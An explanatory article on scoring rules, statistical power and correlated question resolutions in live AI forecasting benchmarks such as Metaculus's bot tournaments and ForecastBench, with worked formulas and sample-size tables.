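# Statistical power and correlated resolutions in live AI forecasting benchmarks

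## How a live forecasting benchmark scores AI systems

In a live forecasting benchmark, AI systems give probabilities for events that have not happened yet, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. The entrants are large language models or programs ("bots") built around them, often with a news search attached. Two long-running examples are the bot tournaments of Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, and ForecastBench, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute. Both rank AI systems and compare them with skilled human forecasters. The reliability of these rankings depends on how many questions have resolved, meaning that their outcomes are settled, and on how far those questions provide independent evidence.

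In the third quarter of 2024, Metaculus asked the bots in its first tournament whether "Rockstar" would win a certain music award. The question was open for 24 hours, and only each bot's last forecast counted. One entrant, mf-bot-3, was a simple Metaculus program that sent a fixed prompt to Anthropic's language model Claude. The prompt, which Metaculus has changed little since, contains the question, some background, the criteria for a Yes and a summary of the news. It tells the model to write down the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to No and one that leads to Yes, and then a probability. The model gave "Rockstar" a 1% chance of winning, while the median forecast among the bots was 62%. "Rockstar" won, so Metaculus resolved the question as Yes, and mf-bot-3 scored −383 on a scale where 0 means level with the other entrants.

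### Why the organisers wait

Testing on past events, or back-testing, would be much quicker, but a language model may remember how events turned out if they happened before its knowledge cut-off, the date when its training text ends. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave several reasons why asking only about events after the cut-off is a weak remedy. Published cut-offs are usually estimates from the first stage of training, and later stages can add newer facts. Each new generation of models also has a later cut-off, so a question set that was clean for one generation is useless for the next. Developers gain financially from a good result and can tune a system to any fixed set of questions. A bot that searches the web may also find the answer on a page written after the event, even if its developer has set a date filter.

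When a question asks who will win an award that a jury has not yet given, the bot cannot recall the winner, look it up, or influence the jury's decision.

Live testing has its own drawbacks. A new model has no record until its questions resolve, and nobody can repeat a round under the same conditions because the web will have changed. A bot can also still copy somebody else's forecast, so Metaculus hides the forecasts of bots and humans from one another while a question is open. ForecastBench, by contrast, gives entrants a market price with many of the questions, so a good score means something different there.

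### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with Yes as 1 and No as 0, averaged over questions. Lower is better. On the "Rockstar" question it works out as follows:

- forecast of 62%: (0.62 − 1)² = 0.144
- forecast of 1%: (0.01 − 1)² = 0.980

Anyone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, whatever happens.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Here higher is better, and the best possible score is 0:

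- forecast of 62%: ln 0.62 = −0.48
- forecast of 1%: ln 0.01 = −4.61

The two scores penalize confident mistakes very differently. A single Brier score cannot be worse than 1, whereas the log score has no floor, and Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives minus infinity as the score for putting 0% on the correct outcome. If mf-bot-3 had answered 0.1% instead of 1%, its Brier score would have worsened by only 0.018 and its log score by 2.3. One bad miss can therefore greatly lower an average of log scores, as the −383 did. That figure is a peer score, which is the bot's log score minus the average log score of the other entrants, multiplied by 100. Spread over 100 questions, that one answer lowers the bot's average by almost 4 points per question.

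What the two scores have in common is that they are strictly proper. In the sense that Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give to the term, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability, and every other report does worse. For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough. If the forecaster believes that the probability is *p* but reports *f*, its expected score is

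*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

The first term on the right is the uncertainty of the event itself, which the forecaster cannot reduce. The second is a penalty that is zero only when *f* = *p*. The expected log score is *p* ln *f* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*), whose maximum is also at *f* = *p*.

Scoring the plain gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, would lose this property. A forecaster who believes in 70% would expect a gap of 0.42 by saying so but only 0.30 by claiming 100%, and so would score better by exaggerating. Under the Brier score, where lower is also better, the honest answer has an expected score of 0.21 and the exaggerated one 0.30. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, makes the same point about absolute error. The post also introduced the Brier Index, now the main figure on the ForecastBench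 leaderboard, which equals (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Perfect foresight gives 100% and a constant answer of 50% gives 50%. The post first described the index as strictly proper too, but the Forecasting Research Institute published a correction after a reader objected that on a single question it reduces to the plain gap. The ranking is unaffected because the institute averages the Brier scores before converting them to the index, which preserves the order of the forecasters.

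Averages of this kind compare two forecasters fairly only if both faced equally hard questions. Metaculus compares entrants on the same questions. Entrants join ForecastBench at different times, so it needs a difficulty adjustment to compare forecasters who answered different questions. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) explains that this adjustment penalizes a poor forecast less if the question was hard and rewards a good forecast less if the question was easy.

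### What one outcome can tell

If an event's true probability is 70%, the best possible forecast is 70%, but three times in ten the event won't happen. When it doesn't happen, the 70% forecast scores 0.49 and looks worse than a 50% forecast, which scores 0.25.

Two forecasters can be compared by their score difference, which is one forecaster's score minus the other's on the same question. For example, an event might have a 70% chance of happening, with a good forecaster saying 70% and an uninformed one saying 50%. With Brier scores, the good forecaster wins by 0.16 if the event happens and loses by 0.24 if it doesn't, an average advantage of 0.04. That average is several times smaller than the difference on any single question. Even after ten independent questions like this one, the uninformed forecaster has the better total about 15% of the time. Two good systems differ by much less, so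 telling them apart takes many more questions.

Statisticians have standard tools for deciding what an average score difference is worth:

- A *confidence interval* is a range around the measured average. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions, would catch the true average 95 times in 100.
- A *significance test* starts from the assumption that the two forecasters are equally good and asks how often luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the measured one. That frequency is the p-value, and by convention a result below 5% counts as significant.
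- *Statistical power* is the chance that a test detects a true difference of a given size. Where power is low, "not significant" means very little.

Even careful readers can mistake a statistically insignificant difference for evidence that two groups forecast almost equally well. A reader commenting on a Metaculus post about one set of tournament results admitted to having taken "not with statistical significance" as a sign that bots were almost as good as the professionals. The reader then noticed that a study with a single question could have produced the same result.

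Both the interval and the test need an estimate of how much the average would vary by chance. The usual t-test estimates this from the spread of the score differences, assuming that the questions are independent and that extreme scores are rare. Metaculus found more extreme scores than a bell curve would produce, so it checked its t-test with a bootstrap, which redraws the questions at random many times, with repeats allowed, and records how much the average moves. The bootstrap does not assume a bell curve, but it does not by itself account for questions whose outcomes are correlated.

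Making many comparisons at once also raises the chance of a false positive. If 20 bots were exactly as good as the human benchmark, and the organisers tested each at the 5% level on separate questions, there would be a 64% chance that at least one appeared significantly different. Leaderboards are much longer than that. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, counted 527 forecasters on ForecastBench with enough resolved questions for a test. If every one of them equalled some reference forecast, about 13 would still have a 95% interval entirely on the winning side. Organisers can require stronger evidence from each entrant or decide before the comparison which entrants to include.

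### How the two benchmarks work

The Metaculus tournaments began in July 2024 as a quarterly series and are now part of a programme called FutureEval. According to Metaculus, the main tournament runs every four months with $50,000 in prizes, and a smaller one, MiniBench, runs every two weeks. Developers enter bots that must forecast without human involvement and post their reasoning with each forecast. Metaculus also enters its own bots, which run different language models on one standard prompt. The first two tournaments had only yes/no questions, but later ones also have numeric and multiple-choice questions. In the spring of 2026 there were 297 scored questions, and a team of ten paid human forecasters, the Pros, answered 99 of them. To guard against lucky picks, Metaculus chooses its bot team by performance on the questions the Pros did not answer, and then compares the two teams on the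 questions both answered. On yes/no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The bot team's head-to-head score is 100 × ln(bot forecast ÷ Pro forecast) if the outcome is Yes, and the same formula with the probabilities of No if it is No. If the bots give 60%, the Pros give 70% and the true probability is 70%, the bot team scores −15 on a Yes and +29 on a No, an average of about −2. Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* gives an example in which the true probability of every question is 50%, one forecaster says 50% and another says 28% or 72% at random. The second averages about −11 against the first. Some tournaments have also given related questions less weight, because questions that depend on the same event carry less information than the same number of independent questions.

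ForecastBench is larger and almost wholly automatic. Every two weeks the Forecasting Research Institute issues 500 yes/no questions, half of them market questions and half dataset questions. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms (Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative); one from the September 2025 round was "Will a human step foot on Mars by 2030?" Software generates dataset questions by filling in templates from regularly updated data series, such as share prices, economic statistics, Wikipedia tables or counts of riots and protests. Entrants give one forecast for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question. Those eight differ only in their horizon, the time between the forecast and the date the question is due to resolve, which ranged from 7 days to 10 years in the original design. The software draws the questions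 ten days before forecasts are due and stores that day's market price, so the price forecasters receive (the shown price) is about ten days old. Entrants in the public rounds get the file at midnight, Universal Time, and have until the end of the day to submit. According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, the first resolutions arrive 14 days later, and a new system joins the main leaderboard, called the tournament board, after 50 days. The tournament board permits any tools and gives market and dataset questions equal weight in the overall score. A preliminary board ranks systems earlier, on dataset questions alone, and a baseline board covers language models on their own, without the shown price. The human benchmark is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments,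 who each received 20 questions from a set of 200 in July 2024. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), the institute announced a new superforecaster round for the autumn of 2026.

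## How many independent questions it takes to tell two forecasters apart

The number of questions needed depends mostly on how far apart the two forecasters' probabilities are. If one gives 90% to events that the other puts at 10%, a handful of resolved questions will show who is right. If one says 52% and the other 50%, it takes more than 15,000 questions, even when 52% is exactly correct. These figures and the calculations below assume that all questions are independent, so a real benchmark, where some questions are related, needs more questions.

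### How much luck there is in one question

Suppose that an event has a true probability *q*. One forecaster reports *p*. The other, who might be a rival bot or simply the market price, reports *b*. If *X* stands for the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), the difference between their Brier scores is

δ = (*b* − *X*)² − (*p* − *X*)²,

which is positive when *p* did better. After multiplying out the squares, the *X*² terms cancel and leave

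δ = (*b*² − *p*²) − 2*X*(*b* − *p*).

Only *X* is random here. Its average is *q*, so the average of δ is

*b*² − *p*² − 2*q*(*b* − *p*) = (*b* − *q*)² − (*p* − *q*)².

This average is the *edge* of *p* over *b*. It compares how far each forecaster is from the true probability, in squared terms. The variance of a yes/no outcome is *q*(1 − *q*), and multiplying *X* by 2(*b* − *p*) multiplies its variance by the square of that number. The variance of the score difference is therefore

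Var(δ) = 4*q*(1 − *q*)(*b* − *p*)².

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) proves the same formula and uses it to plan a live benchmark in which AI agents forecast questions from the prediction market Polymarket. A blockchain records the forecasts, and each agent's main score is its edge over the market price.

In the earlier example of a 70% event, where the good forecaster's edge was 0.04, the variance is 4 × 0.21 × 0.04 = 0.0336. The standard deviation, which is the typical size of the swing, is therefore about 0.18, more than four times the edge.

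If the two forecasters give the same probability, the edge and the variance are zero, and the question provides no evidence about who is better. If they disagree, the higher forecast scores better when the event happens and the lower one scores better when it doesn't, so the worse forecaster always has some chance of winning the question.

### From one question to many

The average of *n* independent score differences has a standard error equal to the standard deviation of one difference divided by √*n*. To have 80% power in a test with a 5% false-positive rate, the true edge must be about 2.49 standard errors. Of these, 1.645 keep luck alone from crossing the significance line more than 5% of the time, and another 0.842 let a real edge cross it 80% of the time. Solving for *n* gives

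*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 4*q*(1 − *q*)(*b* − *p*)² ÷ edge²,

and the squared sum at the front is about 6.2.

This is a one-sided test of whether *p* is better than *b*. An organiser who compares two bots without knowing in advance which is better needs a two-sided test, which requires about 27% more questions because 1.96 replaces 1.645 and 7.85 replaces 6.2.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume that *q* is 0.5 and that the agent's forecast is always 15 percentage points from the market price. The formula then simplifies to 0.139 ÷ edge². Detecting an edge of 0.05 takes 56 predictions, an edge of 0.02 takes about 350 (50 rounds of seven questions), an edge of 0.01 takes about 1,400, and an edge of 0.005 takes about 5,600.

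The weakness of this table is that it changes the edge while holding the gap between the forecasts at 15 points. The two are closely linked. The edge can also be written as

(*b* − *p*)² + 2(*b* − *p*)(*p* − *q*),

and the last term vanishes when *p* = *q*. A forecaster who reports the true probability thus has an edge of exactly the gap squared, which at 15 points is 0.0225. Other rows of the table describe forecasters who leave the market price by 15 points and go too far or not far enough. In the row for an edge of 0.01, the agent moves 15 points when the right move was 11. In the row for 0.05, it moves 15 when the right move was 24. Such agents could exist, but there is no reason to expect every agent to be equally bold whatever its skill.

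For a forecaster who reports the truth, putting the squared gap in place of the edge gives

*n* = 6.18 × 4*q*(1 − *q*) × gap² ÷ gap⁴ = 6.18 × 4*q*(1 − *q*) ÷ gap².

At *q* = 0.5, the number of questions needed is 6.18 ÷ gap². Detecting a 5-point gap takes about 2,500 questions (6.18 ÷ 0.0025), and detecting a 10-point gap takes about 620 (6.18 ÷ 0.01).

| Gap between the forecasts | Edge of a truthful forecaster | Questions (one-sided test) | Questions (two-sided test) | Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's formula for the same edge |
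|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 2,470 | 3,140 | 22,300 |
| 10 points | 0.0100 | 620 | 785 | 1,390 |
| 15 points | 0.0225 | 275 | 350 | 275 |
| 20 points | 0.0400 | 155 | 195 | 87 |

The two approaches agree only when the edge is 15 points. For smaller edges, the fixed gap makes the task look much harder than it is for a truthful forecaster, because it assumes more luck than such small disagreements can produce. For larger edges, it makes the task look too easy.

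Luck affects the comparison less when events have more lopsided odds. The factor 4*q*(1 − *q*) falls from 1 at a true probability of 50% to 0.36 at 90%, so detecting a gap of 5 points takes about 890 questions instead of 2,470. But gaps between good forecasters also tend to be smaller on such events, since there is less room between 90% and certainty.

In practice, the gap between two forecasters varies from question to question. If all the events are close to even odds, a comparison reaches 80% power when the squared gaps add up to about 6.2. Suppose two bots agree on 900 questions and differ by 20 percentage points on another 100. Their squared gaps add up to only 4, so the 1,000-question benchmark is too small, although 155 questions with 20-point gaps would have been enough. The total number of questions is therefore a poor guide to a benchmark's power unless the forecasters disagree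 on a good share of them.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov propose scoring only the questions on which an agent clearly disagrees with the market. They argue that the standard error shrinks as the agent's forecast moves further from the market price, but under their own variance formula it grows in proportion to that gap. Large disagreements help because an accurate forecaster's edge grows with the square of the gap, faster than the noise. Dropping the other questions gains almost nothing, because a question on which the agent and the market agree adds neither edge nor noise.

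The same arithmetic works for the log score if the gap between the forecasters is measured in log odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). Changing the outcome from No to Yes shifts the difference between their log scores by this gap, so the variance of the difference is *q*(1 − *q*) times the gap squared. In the earlier example of Metaculus' head-to-head score, where the bots lost to the Pros by about 2 points on average, the standard deviation is 20 points. The Pros would need about 540 such questions for an 80% chance of a significant lead. They answered 99 in the spring of 2026.

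### Two imperfect forecasters

Everything so far has assumed that one of the two forecasters knows the true probability. On a leaderboard nobody does, and this makes a comparison harder. Suppose that one bot's forecasts are typically 8 points from the true probability and another's are typically 10 points from it, that their errors are unrelated, and that the events are close to even odds. The better bot's edge is 0.10² − 0.08² = 0.0036. The average squared gap between the two bots is larger than either bot's own squared error, because the errors add up: 0.10² + 0.08² = 0.0164. The formula then gives

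6.18 × 0.0164 ÷ 0.0036² ≈ 7,800 questions.

It would take about 1,700 independent questions to tell a truthful forecaster from a rival over which it had the same edge. Most of the extra questions needed to compare the two bots are for averaging out disagreements in which both are wrong.

The number of questions needed to rank the bots falls again if they answer the same questions and make similar errors. With a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, the average squared gap drops to 0.0036 and the number needed returns to about 1,700.

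### Why comparisons use the same questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide for people who test language models, sets out what a benchmark gains from a paired comparison, in which both models answer the same questions. If two models answer separate random samples of *n* questions, the variance of the difference between their average scores is

(Var(*A*) + Var(*B*)) ÷ *n*.

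If they answer the same questions, it is

(Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2Cov(*A*, *B*)) ÷ *n*,

where the covariance measures how far the two scores rise and fall together. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so the covariance is usually positive and the paired comparison has less noise. When both scores vary equally, pairing removes a share of the variance equal to their correlation.

Miller's illustration understates this gain. Miller assumes that each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5, which makes the covariance 1/24. Pairing then halves the variance of the difference, from 1/6 to 1/6 − 2/24 = 1/12, whereas Miller reports a fall of only a third, to 1/9.

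The slip carries over into the sample-size example. For a two-sided test, Miller's formula in its simplest form is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the score difference ÷ difference².

Miller uses a variance of 1/9 to calculate that detecting a difference of 3 percentage points with 80% power takes 969 questions, and suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. With a variance of 1/12, the required number is 727. Both numbers are for ordinary test scores between 0 and 1, where a difference of 0.03 is modest. A Brier difference of 0.03 between two good forecasters would be large, although the noise in their score difference is also smaller.

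The full version of the formula divides the variance into a part from the choice of questions and a part from randomness in the models' answers. Organisers can reduce the second part by asking each model the same question several times. In live forecasting, this averages out random variation in a model's probabilities, but it doesn't reduce the randomness of the outcome, because each event happens only once.

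Forecasters also share the luck of the outcome, which two models taking an exam do not. If an event with a 10% chance happens, everyone who gave it a low probability gets a bad score. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and compared their errors (forecast minus outcome). The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, but the average hardly changed when Spiro removed the 27% of questions where this seemed likely.

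The correlations don't establish Spiro's conclusion that the three models act like a single oracle with some noise, because every error contains the same outcome. Two forecasters with unrelated probabilities would still have strongly correlated errors by this measure. The source of the correlation doesn't matter for a paired comparison, however, because the shared outcome is part of what cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Spiro measured signed errors, not Brier scores, so the correlation of 0.77 only roughly indicates how much variance pairing would remove.

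Karger and colleagues explain the gain with an extreme case in which Model A beats Model B by the same tiny amount on every question. Each model's own average may be very uncertain, because some questions are much harder than others, but the difference between the models never varies, so a test on the differences would find A better however small the gap. Real pairs of forecasters approach this case to different degrees but cannot reach it when predicting uncertain yes/no events, because the worse forecaster can always score better on any question where they disagree.

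Karger and colleagues' first ForecastBench results show the gain from pairing. The superforecasters' median scored 0.096 (95% interval 0.076 to 0.116) and the general public's median scored 0.121 (0.101 to 0.141), so the intervals overlap a good deal. If the two groups had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of their difference would have been about 0.014, and a gap of 0.025 would not have been significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level. The paired test gave a p-value below 0.001, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.008 or less. Readers who judge a leaderboard by whether two intervals overlap will therefore miss differences that a paired test can detect. However, the paired test treated the questions as independent, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it look more precise than it is.

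Miller also turns the formula around to find the smallest detectable difference for a benchmark that already has a fixed number of questions. It is 2.8 times the standard deviation of the score difference, divided by √*n*. With a standard deviation of 0.10, which is what a steady 10-point gap produces at even odds, the results are:

- 100 questions: 0.028
- 1,000 questions: 0.009
- 10,000 questions: 0.003

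A truthful forecaster with a 10-point gap has an edge of only 0.01, so 100 questions fall well short, and 1,000 are just enough.

### Simulated tournaments

A simulation can test these formulas without assuming that every gap is the same. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) recommends a procedure for experiments on language technology. The researcher assumes a true difference, generates many artificial data sets that contain it, and runs the planned test on each one. The power is the share of data sets in which the test finds the difference in the right direction.

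Nikos Bosse did this for forecasting while working at Metaculus, and published the results in *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*. The simulation repeated the following steps 1,000 times:

1. Draw 1,000 true probabilities, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.
2. Draw a yes/no outcome for each event from its true probability.
3. Create a perfect forecaster, who reports the true probabilities, and four noisy ones. The noise is a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 1, added to the log odds.
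4. Score all the forecasts with the log score, and compare each noisy forecaster with the perfect one in a paired t-test, using different numbers of questions.

Bosse added the noise in log odds because the same step in percentage points matters more near 0% or 100%. A move from 50% to 55% is a small change, while a move from 94.5% to 99.5% raises the odds from about 17 to 1 to about 199 to 1. A noise level of 0.5 put the forecaster 6.5 percentage points from the truth on average.

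With 100 questions and what Bosse considered a fairly large difference in skill, the test came out significant less than half the time. Comparing average scores was not very reliable either. In a 50-question tournament, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time, and the forecaster with half as much noise did so about 24% of the time.

The variance formula for the log score gives nearly the same numbers. At a noise level of 0.5, the noisy forecaster loses about 0.021 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.20. Over 50 questions the standard error is 0.029, so the noisy forecaster should come out ahead about 24% of the time, as it did. The same calculation gives a power of only about 17% at 100 questions and 80% at 750 to 800. For the noisiest forecaster, 80% power takes a little over 200 questions. With the Brier score, a noise level of 0.5 also requires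 close to 800 questions, so the choice between the two scores makes little difference here.

A reader of Bosse's post did a simpler check with the binomial distribution. Suppose every event has a 45% chance of happening, an accurate forecaster always says 45%, and an inaccurate one always says 55%. The inaccurate forecaster wins whenever more than half of the events happen, which has a 24% chance with 51 questions and still an 8% chance with 201.

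Another reader asked whether a difference matters if 100 questions are too few to detect it. The reply was that a forecaster who is consistently off by 10 percentage points is meaningfully worse, and that standard tests have trouble detecting even this. Someone deciding whether to rely on a forecast can make a different choice at 45% than at 55%. The objection is stronger for much smaller gaps, where a benchmark would need many thousands of questions to detect a difference with little practical effect.

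Low power also distorts significant results. Card and colleagues warn that significant findings from small experiments tend to exaggerate the true difference and sometimes have the wrong sign. Suppose a truthful forecaster differs from a rival by 5 points on 100 questions with even odds. The true edge is 0.0025 and the standard error is 0.005. In a two-sided test, the observed difference must be at least 0.0098 to be significant, which is almost four times the true edge. Every significant result would therefore greatly exaggerate the difference, and about one in eleven would favour the worse forecaster. If an organiser publishes only the significant comparisons, the published gaps will be too large on average.

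### A simulated leaderboard with real models' names

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov generated all the numbers in the *Foresight Arena* leaderboard with a computer simulation, so the leaderboard is not evidence about Claude, GPT or any other model. It lists five agents under names such as claude-opus-4-5 and gpt-5-2, each with a Brier score, an edge over the market and a p-value. The introduction describes a live evaluation of five language-model agents, but Nechepurenko and Shuvalov state in the results section that the names are placeholders.

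The simulation does work as a test of the statistics. It had 50 rounds of seven questions, or about 350 predictions per agent. Three agents based their forecasts on the true probabilities, and two added noise to the market price. The three informed agents beat the market by 0.003 to 0.005, with standard errors of about 0.0036, so none was significantly better than the market (p-values between 0.18 and 0.33). An agent that guessed at random was 0.139 worse than the market. Thus 350 predictions were enough to detect random guessing, but not to confirm that an agent with access to the true probabilities was better than the market.

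For edges as large as those in the simulation, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that reaching 80% power would take between 2,200 and 15,500 predictions. The fixed gap of 15 points is misleading here too, because a standard error of 0.0036 over 350 predictions corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.067 per prediction, less than half of what their formula assumes. If the best agent's true edge were 0.0049, as in the simulation, about 1,200 predictions would be enough, compared with about 5,800 under their formula.

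Their advice for shorter runs is too lenient, however. They recommend at least 20 rounds, or 140 predictions, before drawing any conclusions about the ranking of agents, but detecting an edge of 0.03, which they describe as the mark of a clearly skilled agent, takes 155 predictions according to their own table. They also expect 200 rounds, or about 1,400 predictions, to give a definitive ordering of leading language models. That is enough by their formula to detect an edge of 0.01, but the three best agents in their simulation are within 0.0015 of one another.

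### The claim that it takes 1,000 questions

FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, says in its post *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* that it takes 1,000 or more hard questions to distinguish a good forecaster from a great one. The post doesn't derive this number, but it is reasonable if "great" means close to the true probabilities. With 1,000 questions at even odds, a two-sided test has 80% power to separate a forecaster who gives the true probabilities from one who is 9 percentage points off. In Bosse's simulation, where the odds vary, it takes 750 to 800 questions to detect the forecaster who is 6.5 points off on average. But if both forecasters make errors, 1,000 questions can be several times too few, especially if their errors are unrelated. Telling the two imperfect bots apart, for example, takes 7,800.

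FutureSearch used AI agents to write and resolve 1,499 questions about events in late 2025, and tested five language models on them. Gemini 3 Pro had the best Brier score at 0.134, followed by GPT-5 at 0.149 and GPT-5 Mini at 0.155. When FutureSearch redrew the questions at random 10,000 times, Gemini 3 Pro came first every time and GPT-5 came second in 99.1% of the draws. If GPT-5 Mini came second in most of the other draws, the difference between the two GPT models' scores on a single question has a standard deviation of roughly 0.10.

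With that amount of noise, a two-sided test would need roughly 2,000 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the gap of 0.006 between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini. It would need about 350 to detect a gap of 0.015, like the one between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the post, also reports a significant improvement from 0.141 to 0.132 when the forecaster first broke each question into smaller ones. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% power would take just under 1,000 questions. The company's figure therefore fits differences of about 0.01, and smaller differences need more questions.

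The claim also depends on the questions being hard. FutureSearch found that when a question asks whether something a large institution has announced will happen within three months, the answer is almost always No. Two forecasters who have both learned this will give nearly identical low probabilities, so such questions hardly help to separate them. Hard questions don't help either if nobody can do better than 50%. The useful questions are those on which a better forecaster has a reason to give a different probability.

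The ranking's stability across the 10,000 random draws depends on treating the 1,499 questions as independent. FutureSearch removed near-duplicates, but its software could draft up to seven questions from each of 2,500 news articles and company reports.

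## How questions about the same events shrink the sample

In 2024, Metaculus asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with Clade I mpox, a strain of the mpox virus, before January 1, 2025. Each country was a separate yes/no question, but the answers all depended partly on how widely the virus spread. If all 15 outcomes had to be the same, the set would provide no more evidence about forecasting skill than a single question. The real set provides more evidence than that, because the virus can reach one country and miss its neighbour, but less than 15 independent questions would.

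### The effective number of questions

Suppose that a benchmark's questions fall into clusters of *m* and that every score difference has the same variance σ². Two score differences from the same cluster have a correlation of ρ, and two from separate clusters are unrelated. When the organisers add up the score differences in one cluster, each of the *m* questions contributes σ² to the variance of the sum, and each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs contributes a covariance of ρσ². The total is

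*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ² = *m*σ²[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

With *n* questions in *n*/*m* clusters, the variance of the average score difference is σ²[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] ÷ *n*. For independent questions it would be σ² ÷ *n*. The correlated set is therefore as precise as

*n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

independent questions, which is its effective number of questions.

Survey statisticians have long used this correction for people from the same household, and call the term in brackets the design effect. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, apply it to a language model that answers the same problem many times. They stress that as a single cluster grows (*m* = *n*), the effective number rises towards 1/ρ but never passes it. At a correlation of 0.1, the limit is ten. By their calculation, the tenth answer then adds about 0.25 of an independent answer, and the hundredth adds less than 0.01.

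| Within-cluster correlation (ρ) | 15 questions in one cluster | Ceiling for one cluster | 1,000 questions in clusters of 5 | 1,000 questions in clusters of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.8 | 20 | 833 | 290 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 10 | 714 | 169 |
| 0.2 | 3.9 | 5 | 556 | 93 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 | 333 | 39 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 217 | 22 |

The size of the clusters matters as much as the correlation. At ρ = 0.2, the effective sample of a 1,000-question benchmark shrinks by less than half if the questions come in clusters of five, and by more than nine tenths if they come in clusters of fifty. The number of questions needed for a given power grows by the same factor as the effective sample shrinks. Detecting a steady 10-point gap at even odds in a two-sided test takes 785 independent questions, or about 1,410 questions in clusters of five with ρ = 0.2.

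Bay and Yearick point out that the formula still holds when some pairs in a cluster are more correlated than others, as long as ρ is the average over all pairs. A cluster can therefore include neighbouring countries that are closely linked and distant ones that are hardly linked at all. For most question sets, nobody has measured that average. FutureSearch's 1,499 questions came from articles that could each supply up to seven. If every article had supplied three, with ρ at 0.3, the set would be equivalent to about 940 independent questions.

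### Correlation between score differences

The ρ in the formula is the correlation between score differences, which can be very different from the correlation between outcomes. The Brier score difference between forecasts *p* and *b*, (*b*² − *p*²) − 2*X*(*b* − *p*), varies only with the outcome *X*, so the covariance between the score differences on two questions is

4(*b*₁ − *p*₁)(*b*₂ − *p*₂)Cov(*X*₁, *X*₂).

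Dividing by the standard deviations gives the correlation between the two outcomes, with its sign reversed if the forecaster with the higher forecast on one question has the lower forecast on the other.

Suppose mpox will reach either all 15 countries or none, with equal chances, and that Bot A says 60% for every country while Bot B says 40%. Bot A gains 0.2 points on Bot B for each Yes and loses 0.2 for each No, so it finishes the cluster either 3 points ahead or 3 points behind. With 15 independent questions, the typical gap would be only 0.77 points. Because the bots disagree about the shared cause, the whole cluster in effect compares them on one event.

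If the bots instead disagree about particular countries, with Bot A higher on eight and lower on seven, the effect of the epidemic's course almost cancels out and the total moves by only 0.2 either way. If both bots give the same probabilities throughout, every score difference is zero, even if both are badly wrong about the epidemic. The cluster then contributes nothing to the comparison, however correlated its outcomes are.

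Score differences can also be correlated when the outcomes are unrelated, because one forecaster may have better information on the subject. A bot that reads health ministry bulletins could have an edge on all 15 mpox questions. An organiser who cares only about mpox can count each question as evidence of that edge. But an organiser who wants to know which bot forecasts better in general has tested them on only one subject, and the other bot could do better on the next one.

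### Where the correlation comes from

The clearest source of correlated resolutions is a set of thresholds on one quantity. In its 2024 tournament, Metaculus turned numeric questions into yes/no ones, such as whether US GDP would exceed 2% and whether it would exceed 4%. A Yes to the second guarantees a Yes to the first. For a simple case, suppose *N* thresholds divide the possible values into *N* + 1 equally likely bands, and one bot's forecasts are all higher than its rival's by the same few percentage points. The number of Yes outcomes is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to *N*, and its variance is (*N* + 1)/2 times that for independent questions with the same odds. This corresponds to ρ = 0.5 for any number of thresholds, so in this simple case they never count for more than two independent questions.

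Later Metaculus tournaments avoid the problem by asking for a probability distribution over the number itself. For example, one question in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* asked for the average US price of regular gasoline in April 2026, which might have been split into several questions in 2024. The price turned out to be $4.103 a gallon.

Organisers also repeat questions, or ask about the same quantity at several horizons, as ForecastBench does with its dataset questions. Suppose one question asks whether a share price will be higher in three months and another asks whether it will be higher in six. If the price moves at random with no trend, the answers have a correlation of 0.5, because the first three months count towards both.

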